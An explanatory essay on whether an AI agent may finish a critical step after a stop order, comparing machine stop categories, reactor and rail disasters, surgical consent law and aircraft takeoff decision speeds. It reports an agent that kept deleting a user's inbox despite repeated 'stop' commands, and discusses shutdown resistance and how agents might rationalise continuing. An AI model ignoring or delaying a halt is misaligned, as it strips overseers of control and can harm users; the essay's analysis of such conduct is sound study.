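# Letting an agent finish a critical step before it halts

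## Why halting at once is not always safe

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools or machines over many steps, with little human involvement. Suppose a company has an agent moving its customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent works in blocks of a thousand records, copying each block across, pointing the billing software at the new copies and then deleting the old ones. A manager tells it to stop partway through a block. If it halts immediately, the billing software may charge some customers twice and others not at all. If it continues for another forty seconds, it will finish the block and every customer's account will be in order. But the manager said stop, and people who worry about AI safety want to avoid agents that keep working because they have decided they know better. The company has to decide whether to let the agent finish the block,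 and whether it can do so without giving the agent an excuse to put off every halt.

The problem is older than AI. Surgeons face it when a patient withdraws consent partway through an operation, and pilots face it when something fails late in the takeoff run.

### The order, the halt and what the halt leaves behind

The word "stop" runs together an order, the act of halting and the state that the halt leaves behind. These can come apart.

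A stop order is an instruction to halt from someone entitled to give it. For an AI agent, that person or body is the overseer. The entitlement matters because an agent that halts for anybody is also a hazard. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machines, describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges to a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's.

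An agent can also fail to halt when ordered to. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her inbox anyway. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026) reports that she typed "do not do that" and several variations on "stop" from her phone, but the agent kept deleting and she had to run to the computer that hosted it. *Incident 1542* (2026), in the AI Incident Database, records her explanation that the agent had lost her original instruction when it compressed its record of the conversation. Someone replied to her that the single word "stop" would have worked. The story rests on Yue's own account and screenshots.

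The other gap, between halting and being safe, gets less attention. Perez points out that a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent, and a clean stop has to deal with each of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) says that whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs must halt the agent and, when necessary, reverse its effects.

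A system is in a safe state if people can leave it halted without it causing further harm. A critical step is a part of an operation that leaves things worse if interrupted than if finished or never started. A completion exception is permission to finish a critical step after a stop order and before halting.

In the records case, the agent can halt safely at the end of a block but not in the middle of one. The critical step is therefore one block, not the whole migration, which might run all night. Letting the agent finish the block delays the halt by forty seconds, but letting it finish the migration would amount to ignoring the order. An agent that can define the critical step itself can make it arbitrarily long.

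### How machines with motors stop

Engineers settled part of this long ago for industrial machinery. The international standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories, which Schneider Electric summarises in *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*

- Category 0 cuts power to the actuators (the motors and other parts that move the machine) immediately.
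- Category 1 keeps the power on, uses it to bring the machine to rest, and then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to rest and leaves the power on.

Category 0 gives the least control over what happens next, though it sounds like the safest of these. A turning motor coasts down unless a mechanical brake stops it, as Lenze explains in *Stop-categories (EN 60204)*. The coasting can be dangerous, so Schneider Electric warns people in *Definitions* to stay out of the machine's zone of operation until it ends. In a category 1 stop, the motors do the braking. In robots run by the IRC5, an industrial robot controller, the drive units then lose power after about one second, according to its *Product manual*.

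Category 0 is an immediate stop, which cuts power or ends the process whatever state the system is in. Category 1 is a controlled stop for machinery, which follows a set sequence that ends in a safe state.

Even an emergency stop may be of the second kind. *Emergency stop considerations*, from the motor maker JVL, restates the rule that an emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine, and must override every other function. So a designer may keep the power on after someone presses the emergency stop, but only to brake the machine. A robot halfway along a weld does not finish it. The designer also fixes the stopping sequence in advance, and the machine cannot change it during operation. A completion exception goes further because it lets the work itself continue.

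### An escalator and a chemical reactor

The risk of halting at once depends on the machine. Perez takes the escalator as the simplest case because the danger is visible, anyone nearby can press the stop button, and pressing it is generally safe. An abrupt stop can injure riders, so for ordinary halts operators use a "glide stop" that slows the steps gradually. But in an emergency, delay causes the harm, and nothing the escalator is doing justifies keeping it running. In February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and the steps caught his clothing. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and McCluskey died ten days later.

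Halting a chemical reactor at once can be unsafe, because the running process may be keeping heat and pressure in check. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016) explains that as a reactor gets hotter, the heat it can shed rises linearly, while the heat the reaction produces rises exponentially. If the cooling or the stirrer fails while unreacted material remains, the temperature climbs in proportion to how much is left. This may start a second reaction that adds more heat. The Commission therefore recommends backup power, so that a reaction can finish safely during a power cut.

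The best-known case is Seveso, in northern Italy. A factory there made trichlorophenol, an ingredient for disinfectant, and one stage of the process boiled off a solvent. According to Hailwood's *Seveso* (2016), the operating procedure allowed workers to shut the reactor down only before removing any solvent, or after removing all of it and quenching the mixture with cold water. At 6 a.m. on Saturday 10 July 1976, with the plant about to close for the weekend, workers shut the reactor down with 15 per cent of the solvent removed.

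The mixture was then well below the temperature at which it would start to heat itself. But the upper walls of the vessel were at about 300°C, and with the stirrer off, their heat collected in a thin layer at the surface until that layer reached that temperature. Six and a half hours after the shutdown, a safety disc burst, and a cloud containing dioxin contaminated about 1,800 hectares. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, attributes no human deaths to the dioxin in *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976*. About 200 people developed skin lesions, according to Marsh (2023), in *Batch Reactor Toxic Material Release*, and around 80,000 animals were slaughtered to keep the dioxin out of the food chain.

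Seveso is an unusually clear example of a critical step, since the written procedure marked a safe stopping point before and after it. It is a weaker argument for always finishing such a step. Workers could have cooled the mixture by adding a large amount of water, and they left the cooling supply off because, Marsh notes, they thought the reactor would cool by itself. Nobody had to start a batch that would still be running when the shift ended, either. One of Marsh's lessons is to plan batches that fit the time available, which avoids the choice between halting and finishing.

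Sometimes the shutdown is itself the critical step. In 2012 a steam failure at a Mitsui plant in Japan led to an emergency shutdown, in which an automatic system fed nitrogen and emergency cooling water to a reactor and kept its contents stirred. According to Hailwood, the temperature had not dropped after about 70 minutes, so staff disengaged the automatic system, which cut off the nitrogen and the stirring. The upper layer of liquid had no cooling coil and slowly heated up. About an hour and a half later the reactor burst, killing one person and injuring 21.

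For these reasons, trained operators shut down process plants in a written order. Perez describes an automatic backup, in which sensors and valves bring the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. In a common design, a loss of power also brings the plant to that state. Where engineers can build a system this way, the conflict between halting at once and halting safely mostly disappears, because even an abrupt halt leaves the system in a safe state.

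### The parked train at Lac-Mégantic

Railways rely on the same idea, and its failure contributed to a disaster in Quebec in 2013. On the evening of 5 July, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, about seven miles uphill from the town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer set seven hand brakes and left one locomotive running, which powered a compressor that kept up the pressure in the air brakes. Shortly before midnight, the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters cut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, in keeping with railway instructions, and the fire went out.

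The train was now parked with every engine off, and it appeared fully stopped. *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*, by the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, reconstructs the next hour. The engine stopped at 23:58, and soon afterwards air began leaking from the brakes at about one pound per square inch a minute. Holding the train on that slope took roughly 146,700 pounds of braking force. The hand brakes supplied 48,600 pounds. The air brakes supplied 215,500 at first, but by 00:58 the leak had cut this to 97,400. The total was then 146,000 pounds, just under what the slope required, and the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles an hour and derailed near the centre of town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

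Cutting a locomotive's electrical power usually makes the brakes come on. On this locomotive, the device that triggers the brakes was wired directly to the battery, so it stayed powered and the brakes did not come on. When investigators tested eight of the railway's locomotives, five had the same fault.

The shutdown was one of several causes, and not the main one. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* lists 18 causes and contributing factors, and puts the number of hand brakes needed to hold the train without air brakes at between 17 and 26. With that many set, turning off the engine would have been harmless. The firefighters were right to shut down the burning engine, but it was also helping to hold the train, and nobody put anything in its place. The railway sent a track foreman to the scene who had no background in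 operating locomotives.

### Why people want agents to obey without argument

Giving AI agents the same latitude as a reactor crew is riskier than these examples might suggest, because a capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and work around it. A train, as Perez puts it, resists stopping only through its momentum.

A language model by itself only produces text. In an agent, a surrounding program holds the accounts and passwords and turns that text into actions. An overseer can therefore stop the agent immediately from outside, whatever the model produces, by revoking a password or ending the program. This works much like a category 0 stop and has the same weakness, because it doesn't bring the work to a safe stopping point first. A controlled stop does, but it may need the agent's cooperation.

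The field calls that cooperation corrigibility, meaning an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without interfering. Its opposite is shutdown resistance, in which a system prevents or delays its own halt against instructions. Theorists expected such resistance well before anyone observed it, reasoning that staying switched on is useful for almost any goal. The goal of moving records would be enough to make the agent in the records case resist, even without anything like a fear of death, because it could not move records once halted.

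Another reason for an agent to obey a stop order without argument is that overseers often give one because they doubt the agent's judgement. The agent may have misread the task, or an intruder may have given it false instructions. In that case, its opinion that finishing the critical step would be safer comes from the same faulty reasoning, and finishing may be the harm the overseer was trying to prevent.

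A finite penalty for ignoring a stop order does not guarantee that an agent will obey it. If the penalty is 1,000 points, the agent does better by ignoring the order whenever the task is worth 1,001 points or more, and a bigger penalty only raises that threshold. Perez cites a proof by Alessio Benavoli and colleagues that the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any task reward. They propose ranking the stop command above every other objective, so that the agent compares its options on obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. Under that ranking, the agent in the records case halts mid-block every time, unless the order itself includes permission to finish.

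Benavoli and colleagues say their scheme depends on the systems around the agent being able to reach a safe state once it has halted. In the records case they cannot, because the billing software keeps reading a half-moved block. The company must either build something that can repair the block after the agent has halted or give the agent permission to finish moving it.

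## Patients who withdraw consent during surgery

Surgeons already have this kind of permission. A patient who is capable of deciding may withdraw consent at any time, even during the operation, and the surgeon must then stop unless stopping at that moment would endanger the patient.

In England, the Department of Health's *Reference guide to consent for examination or treatment* (second edition, 2009) advises that when a patient objects during treatment, the practitioner should stop if at all possible, find out what is wrong and explain what will happen if the procedure is left unfinished. But if stopping would pose a real threat to the patient's life, the practitioner "may be entitled to continue until that risk no longer applies".

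Those last words allow the surgeon to continue only until the danger has passed, even if the operation is unfinished. A surgeon who has just tied off a bleeding artery, with an hour of planned work left, cannot use the bleeding as a reason to complete that work. The phrase "may be entitled" also leaves room for a court to disagree.

The guide's wording is still current. The government lists the guide as guidance for England on the Department of Health and Social Care's page *Reference guide to consent for examination or treatment (second edition)*, and UHNM, an NHS hospital trust in the Midlands, names it in its *Consent Policy* (2021) among the national guidelines it follows. In November 2020 the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, withdrew one document that the guide cites, *Consent* (2008), but the guide's paragraph on withdrawing consent does not rely on that document.

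Medical Protection, an organisation that defends many doctors in court, gives much the same advice. In *Withdrawing consent*, it tells doctors to stop "as soon as it is safe to do so". In its example, a man insists on ending a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, just as the surgeon spots a suspicious growth. The surgeon has a good medical reason to continue for a few more minutes and take a sample, but he stops and explains what he has seen. The patient then agrees to more sedation so that the surgeon can finish.

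### A patient who said stop and then said go on

Canada's leading case followed the same course and ended badly. In December 1980 Giovanna Ciarlariello, who was 49 and worked at a Toronto hospital, came to its emergency department with a severe headache. An artery in her brain had burst at a weak spot, a condition that kills 40 to 50 per cent of patients within weeks. Before surgeons could repair the artery, doctors had to locate the burst by threading a catheter (a thin tube) up from the groin and injecting a dye that shows the arteries on an X-ray.

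Bélanger-Hardy (1993), in *Le consentement aux actes médicaux et le droit à l'autodétermination*, recounts what happened during the second of these tests. The doctor had examined two arteries and begun on the third when Ciarlariello started to moan and scream. She was breathing so fast that her fingers went rigid. The doctor first protected the catheter so that it would not break inside her. When Ciarlariello got her breath back, she told the doctors to stop the test, and they did. They drew the catheter partway out and left the rest in place.

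About ten minutes later a second doctor, Marilyn Keller, told her that one artery remained and would take five minutes. Ciarlariello said they could go on. The last injection set off an extremely rare reaction to the dye, which left her almost completely paralysed. She sued, and after she died her estate carried the case to the Supreme Court.

The estate lost because the judges found that the patient had consented again. But they rejected the lower court's reasoning, which had treated the decision to continue as a matter for medical judgement. Under the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ciarlariello et al. v. Schacter et al* (1993), doctors must stop when a patient withdraws consent "unless to do so would seriously endanger the patient". They may resume only with fresh consent. They need not repeat every risk, but they must tell the patient about any material change in the risks or circumstances.

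Bélanger-Hardy accepts the outcome but doubts how free the second consent was. Ciarlariello had just been through a terrifying episode and was lying on an examination table with a tube in her groin. The doctors asked her permission to continue, which is a little different from offering her a choice between continuing and stopping. Bélanger-Hardy would have preferred the doctors to leave the room while a social worker or one of her daughters explained the decision to Ciarlariello.

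The worry is fair, and it applies outside hospitals too. Anyone who wants to finish can argue that there are "only five minutes left", and here it was true. If the manager in the records case hears about the remaining work only from the agent doing it, she or he is in a similar position.

### How much the surgeon may finish

The doctors had stopped when she asked, so the Supreme Court did not need its exception to decide the case and left the exception's limits vague. On Bélanger-Hardy's narrow reading, a doctor may close an open wound or take out a catheter, because leaving a patient in that condition would be unacceptable, but may not continue the treatment against the patient's will. By that reading, the critical step in Ciarlariello's test was making the catheter safe and did not include the last artery, however little time it needed.

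Courts and health departments differ on how much danger to the patient justifies continuing. The English guidance requires a risk to life. The Canadian exception also covers immediate and serious problems for the patient's health. The broadest exception comes from an American case, *Mims v. Boland* (1964), in which the Georgia Court of Appeals said a doctor may continue if stopping would be "detrimental to the patient's health or life". Read literally, that might let a surgeon finish an entire operation to spare the patient the risks of a second one.

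Damage-control surgery shows how early an operation can stop. Surgeons use it mostly for severe abdominal injuries, and they deliberately leave the operation unfinished because a long repair can kill the patient. Heavy bleeding cools the body and makes the blood acidic, and both keep the blood from clotting, which leads to more bleeding. So the surgeons control the worst bleeding, seal off torn bowel so that it can't leak, and temporarily cover the open abdomen. Then they send the patient to intensive care to be warmed and given blood. They do the repairs a day or two later, and these may include rejoining the ends of a bowel they had closed off.

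Damage control surgery, in which surgeons cut an operation short because of the patient's physical condition, has little to do with consent, since the patients are usually unconscious. But it undercuts the claim that a surgeon who has opened an abdomen must finish the operation before it is safe to stop. Making it possible to stop early took planning and technique, including ways to cover an abdomen left open.

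A patient with a disconnected bowel is safe only temporarily and needs a second operation. Someone who had refused all further surgery could not be left like that for long, so whether a state is safe depends on what help will come afterwards.

### Telling a withdrawal from a cry of pain

People in pain sometimes say "stop" without wanting the treatment to end. The Department of Health says that an apparent objection may be a cry of pain, and that the practitioner may be able to continue with the person's consent after reassuring them.

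The Georgia judges in *Mims* had no precedent for where to draw this line. The patient had a colostomy, a surgical opening from the bowel through the abdomen, and needed an X-ray for which staff fill the bowel with barium. She tried to take the tube from the technician because she knew how to insert it without hurting herself, but he wouldn't let her. She testified that she told the staff she could take no more barium, begged them not to give her any more, and shook so badly that they held her on the table.

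She lost. The judges agreed that a patient can withdraw consent partway through, so that a doctor who continues commits battery, the legal wrong of touching someone without permission. But they required a patient to prove two things:

- The patient's words or actions must have left no room for reasonable doubt that consent was over, and must have come from "a clear and rational mind".
- It must have been medically feasible to stop at that point without harming the patient's health or life.

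The judges took what she described as a protest about pain and about how the staff were doing the procedure. They set a high standard for withdrawing consent because a doctor who continues may face a claim for battery, but if the doctor stops, the patient may die and the doctor may face a malpractice suit or even a criminal charge. They also feared that a lower standard would expose doctors to endless lawsuits whenever treatment went less than perfectly. That may be so, but it is hard to see what more a frightened person on that table could have done, short of finding the right words.

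Later courts kept the test and applied it more generously. In the Kentucky Supreme Court's *Shirley Coulter and Thomas Coulter v. J. Kent Thomas, M.D* (2000), a woman was having a growth removed from her eyelid while an automatic cuff measured her blood pressure. When the cuff inflated, she felt extreme pain and, by her account, said, "Take it off. I can't stand it." The doctor and nurse remembered her saying only that it was tight, a common complaint. The nurse told her it had to stay on and the operation would soon be over. A surgeon later found bleeding around a nerve in that arm.

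The majority held that a jury could treat "take it off" as a withdrawal of consent. They also readily accepted that removing the cuff was feasible, since the staff eventually did so and the operation went on without it. Two judges dissented because they thought neither version of her words amounted to more than a complaint. The case is useful because she withdrew consent to only one part of the surgery, which the staff could stop without affecting the rest.

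In 2011 Donna Zaleskas, who was dying of cancer, had X-rays of a painful leg at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The lead technologist had promised her family that he would stop if the pain became too much. Her mother and sister waited outside the door, and that night her sister wrote that they had heard her "wail and beg for them to stop". More than five years later, under oath, the sister was no longer sure that Donna had said the word "stop". The technologist denied that she had. The two sides also disagreed about whether he had taken five images or all six that the doctor ordered.

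In *Zaleskas v. Brigham and Women's Hospital* (2020), the Massachusetts Appeals Court adopted the Georgia test and sent the battery claim back to the lower court. Complaints of pain still do not withdraw consent in Massachusetts, but a jury could find that "stop", or words to that effect, is enough. Martin (2020), in *"Stop" Signs and Medical Battery*, a lawyer's column for doctors, points out that clinicians now have the difficult task of recognising when a complaint has become a command.

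These courts were deciding years later whether someone should pay damages, so it makes some sense that they wanted unmistakable words. The clinician in the room can simply pause and ask. If the patient was only crying out, this usually takes a minute, but mistaking a real withdrawal for a cry of pain means carrying on against the patient's will. Summer Yue's experience with her email agent suggests that AI agents should also pause and ask, since the possibility that one particular word would have stopped the agent is a weak defence.

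### Who decides that stopping is too dangerous

During an operation the surgeon decides, because nobody else can, but a court can review that judgement afterwards with the help of other doctors. Under the Canadian rule, the exception depends on medical evidence, so the surgeon's own belief is not enough to establish it.

Courts differ on who has to prove what. In Georgia, the patient must prove with medical evidence that stopping was feasible. The woman in *Mims* had no doctor to testify for her, so she would have lost even if her words had been clear. The Massachusetts judges did not require an expert in simple cases, because jurors know enough to decide whether someone can stop taking X-rays, but other procedures may still need one. In Canada, a doctor who relies on a patient's consent must show that the patient understood the explanation.

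The patient's state of mind can decide the case before anyone considers the danger. *Connolly v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust*, a summary by the barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, describes an English case from 2015 in which a 52-year-old woman went in for a test of the arteries around her heart. An attempt to reach the heart through her wrist caused a spasm and pain. Staff found a life-threatening blockage in an artery, turned the test into a treatment and went in through the groin. An artery tore at some point. She said that she had withdrawn her consent before they used the groin.

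The judge rejected her claim because she had not proved that she withdrew consent, and because the painkillers and sedatives had left her without the capacity to do so. He also held that the staff were right to continue once the emergency arose, because stopping would have killed her.

The finding on sedation is awkward because the staff gave her the drugs that then counted against her objection. Many of the patients who are awake enough to object have had some sedation, so a rule that any sedative cancels an objection would leave little of the right to withdraw. The judge did not lay down such a rule and made a finding only about this patient. Still, the burden on Connolly looks heavy compared with another English case of the same year, reported in Mental Health Law Online's *King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C* (2015). In that case, a woman refused the kidney dialysis that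 would probably save her life after a suicide attempt. The hospital had to show that she lacked capacity, and it failed to do so. The difference is partly procedural, since the hospital was asking for permission in advance and Connolly was asking for compensation afterwards.

Guidance for clinicians gives patients who lack capacity more protection than *Connolly* might suggest. The Department of Health accepts that pain, panic and shock can reduce capacity, and that continuing may then be in the person's best interests, but warns against using this "as an excuse to ignore distress". Medical Protection tells doctors to stop for these patients too. Bélanger-Hardy thinks a doctor would be wise to stop if there is the slightest doubt about whether a patient is trying to withdraw consent.

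An AI agent should have even less freedom than a doctor to override a request to stop. If it could disregard a stop order by concluding that its overseer was confused, it would have to stop only when it agreed with the order.

### A patient who would rather die than let the surgeon finish

So far the exception has looked like common sense, because most patients who say "stop" do not want to die. In *Violation of the Patient's Autonomy?*, a post on a bioethics blog, Maurice (2009) describes an awake patient who demands during brain surgery that the surgeon stop at once, even though the patient understands the consequences of leaving the skull open. Surgeons sometimes keep patients awake during these operations so that they can avoid the areas that control movement and sensation. In this case, the surgeon puts the patient under anaesthetic and closes the skull.

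The difficulty is that the same patient could have refused the operation that morning, even if refusing meant death. The Department of Health says explicitly that doctors must respect a capable adult's informed refusal even then, with exceptions only under mental health law. In Massachusetts, this holds even in an emergency. *Shine v. Vega* concerned a doctor who forced a breathing tube on a woman during a severe asthma attack, despite her repeated objections. The state's Supreme Judicial Court held that doctors must respect a capable patient's refusal even when the treatment could save the patient's life.

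The right extends to treatment that has already begun. In 1992 a Quebec court allowed a woman to have her breathing support withdrawn, though she would soon die without it. Bélanger-Hardy notes that Canada's Supreme Court, months after *Ciarlariello*, cited this judgment as confirming that a patient may refuse or interrupt treatment even at the risk of death. It is not obvious how this right fits with an exception for patients in serious danger.

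One defence of the surgeon is that a patient who refuses dialysis dies of kidney failure, whereas the patient on the operating table would die of a wound that the surgeon made only on the understanding that they would also close it. According to the textbook *Bioethics Legal and Clinical Case Studies*, patients may refuse treatment that would help them but have no matching right to choose treatment that would harm them. An operation that ends with the skull open looks more like a harmful procedure than like no procedure.

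The surgeon also has only minutes to decide whether a frightened person with an exposed brain is thinking clearly, and can't undo a wrong decision. Closing the skull takes a limited time, and the patient can still refuse any further treatment afterwards.

However, the right to withdraw rests on a person's control over their own body, and the surgeon does not gain that control because a wound is open. The patient's earlier agreement to have the wound closed does not settle the matter, because the right to withdraw allows people to change their minds about what they agreed to. Giving an anaesthetic makes the problem worse, because it overrides the patient's objection and leaves them unable to repeat it.

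None of the cases described here settles the matter, because no judge had to rule against a clear-headed patient who had plainly said stop and would have died if the doctors had complied. Ciarlariello's doctors stopped. Connolly lacked capacity and had not proved that consent was withdrawn, and the women in Kentucky and Massachusetts were objecting to things that staff could safely have halted.

The surgeon's case for continuing is strongest when there is real doubt about the patient's capacity, as there nearly always would be during surgery. If the patient clearly had capacity, it would be hard to explain why a refusal that binds the surgeon before the operation should not bind during it. The surgeon could avoid some of this difficulty by asking patients beforehand what they want done if they panic halfway through, and by refusing to start without an answer.

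### A donor who backs out when someone else will die

In all of these cases, stopping would endanger the person who asks to stop. In bone-marrow donation, it can endanger someone else. Before some transplants, doctors destroy the recipient's marrow with drugs or radiation over several days. The recipient then cannot make enough blood cells and will probably die without the donor's marrow. The donor may not even have had an anaesthetic by then, and can still decide not to donate.

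The best-known ruling on whether a court can force someone to donate is *McFall v. Shimp*, from Pennsylvania in 1978. Robert McFall had aplastic anaemia, a disease in which the marrow stops making blood cells. His cousin David Shimp took the first tests and matched, but then refused to go further. McFall asked the court to order the donation. The judge called Shimp's refusal morally indefensible but would not compel him, because the law does not require one person to give up part of their body to save another, and he could not see where such a requirement would end. McFall died about two weeks later.

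Shimp backed out before any doctor had relied on him and destroyed McFall's marrow. A donor who backs out afterwards has done something worse, because without the promise the recipient would still have had their own marrow, however diseased, and perhaps time to look for another donor. We normally hold people responsible when they lead others into danger and then leave them there. Donating is also a modest burden compared with the danger to the recipient. It usually involves a needle in the hip bone under anaesthetic, or a few hours connected to a machine that filters cells from the blood.

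I think this makes the donor's conduct very hard to defend.

This does not mean that anyone may take the marrow by force. To enforce the promise, a court would have to order staff to hold down and anaesthetise a healthy, objecting person for somebody else's benefit. The surgical exception does not support this, because it allows a doctor to continue only to protect the patient who said stop. Compulsion might also lead to more deaths overall, if people became less willing to volunteer knowing they could not change their minds.

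The records case is more like the donor's than the surgeon's in one respect, because a half-moved block of records would harm the customers and not the manager who gave the order. But the donor has a right to stop because the body is the donor's own, and a manager has no such claim over a database. Medical law therefore does not directly settle whether an agent may finish a step to protect third parties.

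Doctors can sometimes avoid the problem by collecting and freezing the donor's cells before they destroy the recipient's marrow. The donor can then back out at any time up to the collection without leaving the recipient worse off. The medical drawback is that some cells do not survive the freezing.

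## Aircraft past the decision speed on takeoff

Airline pilots mostly decide before the aircraft moves when it will be too dangerous to stop, whereas a surgeon has to judge this during the operation. For every takeoff, the pilots work out a speed, called V1, and agree that once the aircraft has passed it they will normally take off even if something breaks. V1 marks a commitment point, after which continuing is normally safer than stopping.

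An airliner that loses an engine late in its takeoff run can usually climb away, circle and land. If the pilots brake instead, it may run off the end of the runway at high speed.

### What V1 means and where it comes from

US federal regulations (eCFR) define V1 as the highest speed at which the pilot can take the first action to stop, such as braking or reducing thrust, and still stop the aircraft within the calculated distance. It is also the lowest speed from which the pilot can continue the takeoff after an engine failure. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, explains in its *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety* that "continue" means reaching a height of 35 feet by the end of the runway.

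One speed, V1, can be both the highest at which the pilots can still stop on the runway and the lowest at which they can lose an engine and still take off. On a runway of fixed length, the aircraft's maximum weight depends on V1. A low V1 leaves plenty of room to stop, but the pilots must then be able to take off after losing an engine while the aircraft is still slow. Raising V1 makes it easier to take off on the remaining engines but harder to stop. The weight limit for continuing therefore rises with V1, while the limit for stopping falls. The runway can handle the heaviest aircraft at the speed where the two limits are equal, and this is the V1 that crews typically get from their charts or onboard computer.

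The calculation uses the aircraft's weight and flap setting, the runway's length and slope, the wind and the temperature. The stopping distances come from tests in which pilots cut an engine and brake. Test pilots know the engine will fail, so the manufacturer has to add allowances for airline pilots, who don't. *Takeoff speeds* (2012), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the decision speed, V1, to include the speed the aircraft gains while the pilot recognises the failure and reacts. The FAA sets at least one second for this and adds distance for moving the controls, which typically makes the official stopping distance 400 to 600 feet longer than the tested one.

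None of that is time for deciding, so a pilot who only starts to decide at V1 will brake after it. Many people call V1 the "decision speed", and an article from the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety group, criticizes the FAA and several national accident investigators for doing so.

During the takeoff run, the pilot who is not flying watches the airspeed and calls "V1". One large US airline requires its pilots to finish the call by the time the aircraft reaches V1. Some aircraft make the call automatically.

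All this depends on the pilots entering the right numbers. If a controller changes the runway at the last minute, the UK Civil Aviation Authority wants both pilots to check the new figures independently. It tells crews to refuse the change rather than take off on rushed calculations.

### The cost of three seconds

A short delay uses a lot of runway because the aircraft is still accelerating. Suppose V1 is 141 knots (72.5 metres per second), and the aircraft accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and brakes at 3.

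- A pilot who brakes at V1 needs 72.5² ÷ (2 × 3) = 876 metres to stop.
- A pilot who waits three seconds first travels (72.5 × 3) + (½ × 2 × 3²) = 226.5 metres, by which time the aircraft is moving at 72.5 + (2 × 3) = 78.5 metres per second.
- Braking from that speed takes 78.5² ÷ (2 × 3) = 1,027 metres.
- The total is about 1,254 metres, which is roughly 380 metres more than the first pilot needed.

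In general, if *v* is the speed at V1, *a* the acceleration, *b* the braking rate and *t* the delay, the extra distance is (*vt* + ½*at*²)(1 + *a*/*b*). The first factor is the distance covered during the delay. The second accounts for the extra speed the brakes must remove, which adds two-thirds to that distance in this example.

If the runway were just long enough for a stop from V1, the second pilot's aircraft would run off the end at more than 90 knots. This calculation simplifies by assuming that the brakes take full effect immediately, but the acceleration, just under 4 knots per second, is within the FAA's typical range of 3 to 6.

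Three seconds is not an unusually slow reaction either. *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (van Es, 2010), from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, describes a 1970 Qantas simulator study in which pilots did not know that an engine was about to fail. In 17 per cent of cases, more than four seconds passed between the first call and the pilot's reaction. In a later simulator study, with V1 at 141 knots, pilots reacted faster as the aircraft sped up, but slowed down again as it approached V1, where hesitation is most dangerous.

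### The record of late rejections

The FAA estimates that pilots reject (abandon) about one takeoff in 3,000, and that more than three-quarters of these rejections happen at 80 knots or less, when stopping is easy. It counts 97 rejections that ended in an overrun accident or serious incident among roughly 430 million takeoffs by Western-built jets through the end of 2003. Together, these killed more than 400 people.

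Pilots began 55 per cent of those 97 rejections above V1. The FAA judges that the aircraft could have continued the takeoff and landed safely in about 52 per cent of the 97. Only about a fifth of the 97 involved an engine failure or an engine warning. In one case, a side window came open and the crew rejected the takeoff four knots past V1. The aircraft hit a blast fence and caught fire.

The FAA acknowledges that the 52 per cent figure is a judgement made in hindsight, because nobody can be sure how a takeoff would have gone if the crew had continued. Respecting V1 also isn't enough to prevent an overrun, since 45 per cent of the overruns followed a rejection begun at or below that speed. About a third of the 97 overruns happened on wet, snowy or icy runways, and in several cases the pilots eased off the brakes too soon because they thought they had room to spare.

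Van Es studied only takeoffs that pilots rejected after V1. He collected 135 accidents and serious incidents from 1980 to 2008, including some with propeller aircraft, and found that in 90 per cent of them the aircraft could not stop on the runway. He also compared pilots' decisions before and after 1993, when the industry introduced a training programme on the subject.

| Was rejecting the takeoff correct? | 1980–1993 | 1994–2008 |
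|---|---|---|
| No | 51% | 44% |
| Yes | 33% | 32% |
| Unknown | 16% | 24% |

The drop in wrong decisions may not be real, because the share of unknown cases rose by about as much. The rate of these accidents and incidents per takeoff fell by about 25 per cent, but van Es points out that more reliable engines and better tyres could also explain the fall.

Van Es counted only accidents and serious incidents, so a crew that stopped late with runway to spare may not appear in his data. The 90 per cent is therefore not a pilot's chance of running off the runway after a late rejection. Crews who continue with a burst tyre and land normally are missing too, since airlines rarely report such flights outside their own systems. Without these cases, nobody can work out how much safer it is to continue.

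One FAA finding is less affected by this problem. The agency found virtually no commercial flights in the accident records in which the crew decided to continue the takeoff but the aircraft could not. A crash of that kind would be hard to leave out of the records.

These counts end in 2003 and 2008, but the rule they relate to has not changed. *Rejected Takeoff* (2025), an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, still gives V1 as the highest speed at which a crew should expect to be able to stop safely.

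### When the control tower says stop

In most of these cases, the reason to stop came from the aircraft itself. But a controller can also give the crew an actual order to stop, usually because something is on the runway.

According to *ATC Ordered Aborted Take Offs*, a bulletin from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, the older international procedures let a controller withdraw permission to take off only before the aircraft began to roll. After that, the controller could describe any obstruction, but the aircraft's commander alone decided whether to stop. The procedures now allow a controller to order a rolling aircraft to stop, a change that worried the federation.

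A controller's order to stop a takeoff doesn't bind the pilot absolutely. The British controllers' manual, quoted in a pilots' forum post, *RTO Question*, reserves such orders for serious and imminent danger, and even then accepts that the commander "may consider it safer to continue". Controllers also cannot tell when an aircraft reaches V1, the decision speed, as SKYbrary's *Rejected Take Off* points out, so an order may arrive too late for the crew to obey it safely.

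This is close to a pure completion exception, but it is hard to abuse. The pilots worked out V1 before the order came and can both see the airspeed, so neither can conveniently discover that the aircraft has passed it. The critical step is also short. It ends once the aircraft is safely airborne, and the crew can then return to the airport or divert to another one. (The 2019 order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX was more generous and let aircraft already in the air finish their flights.)

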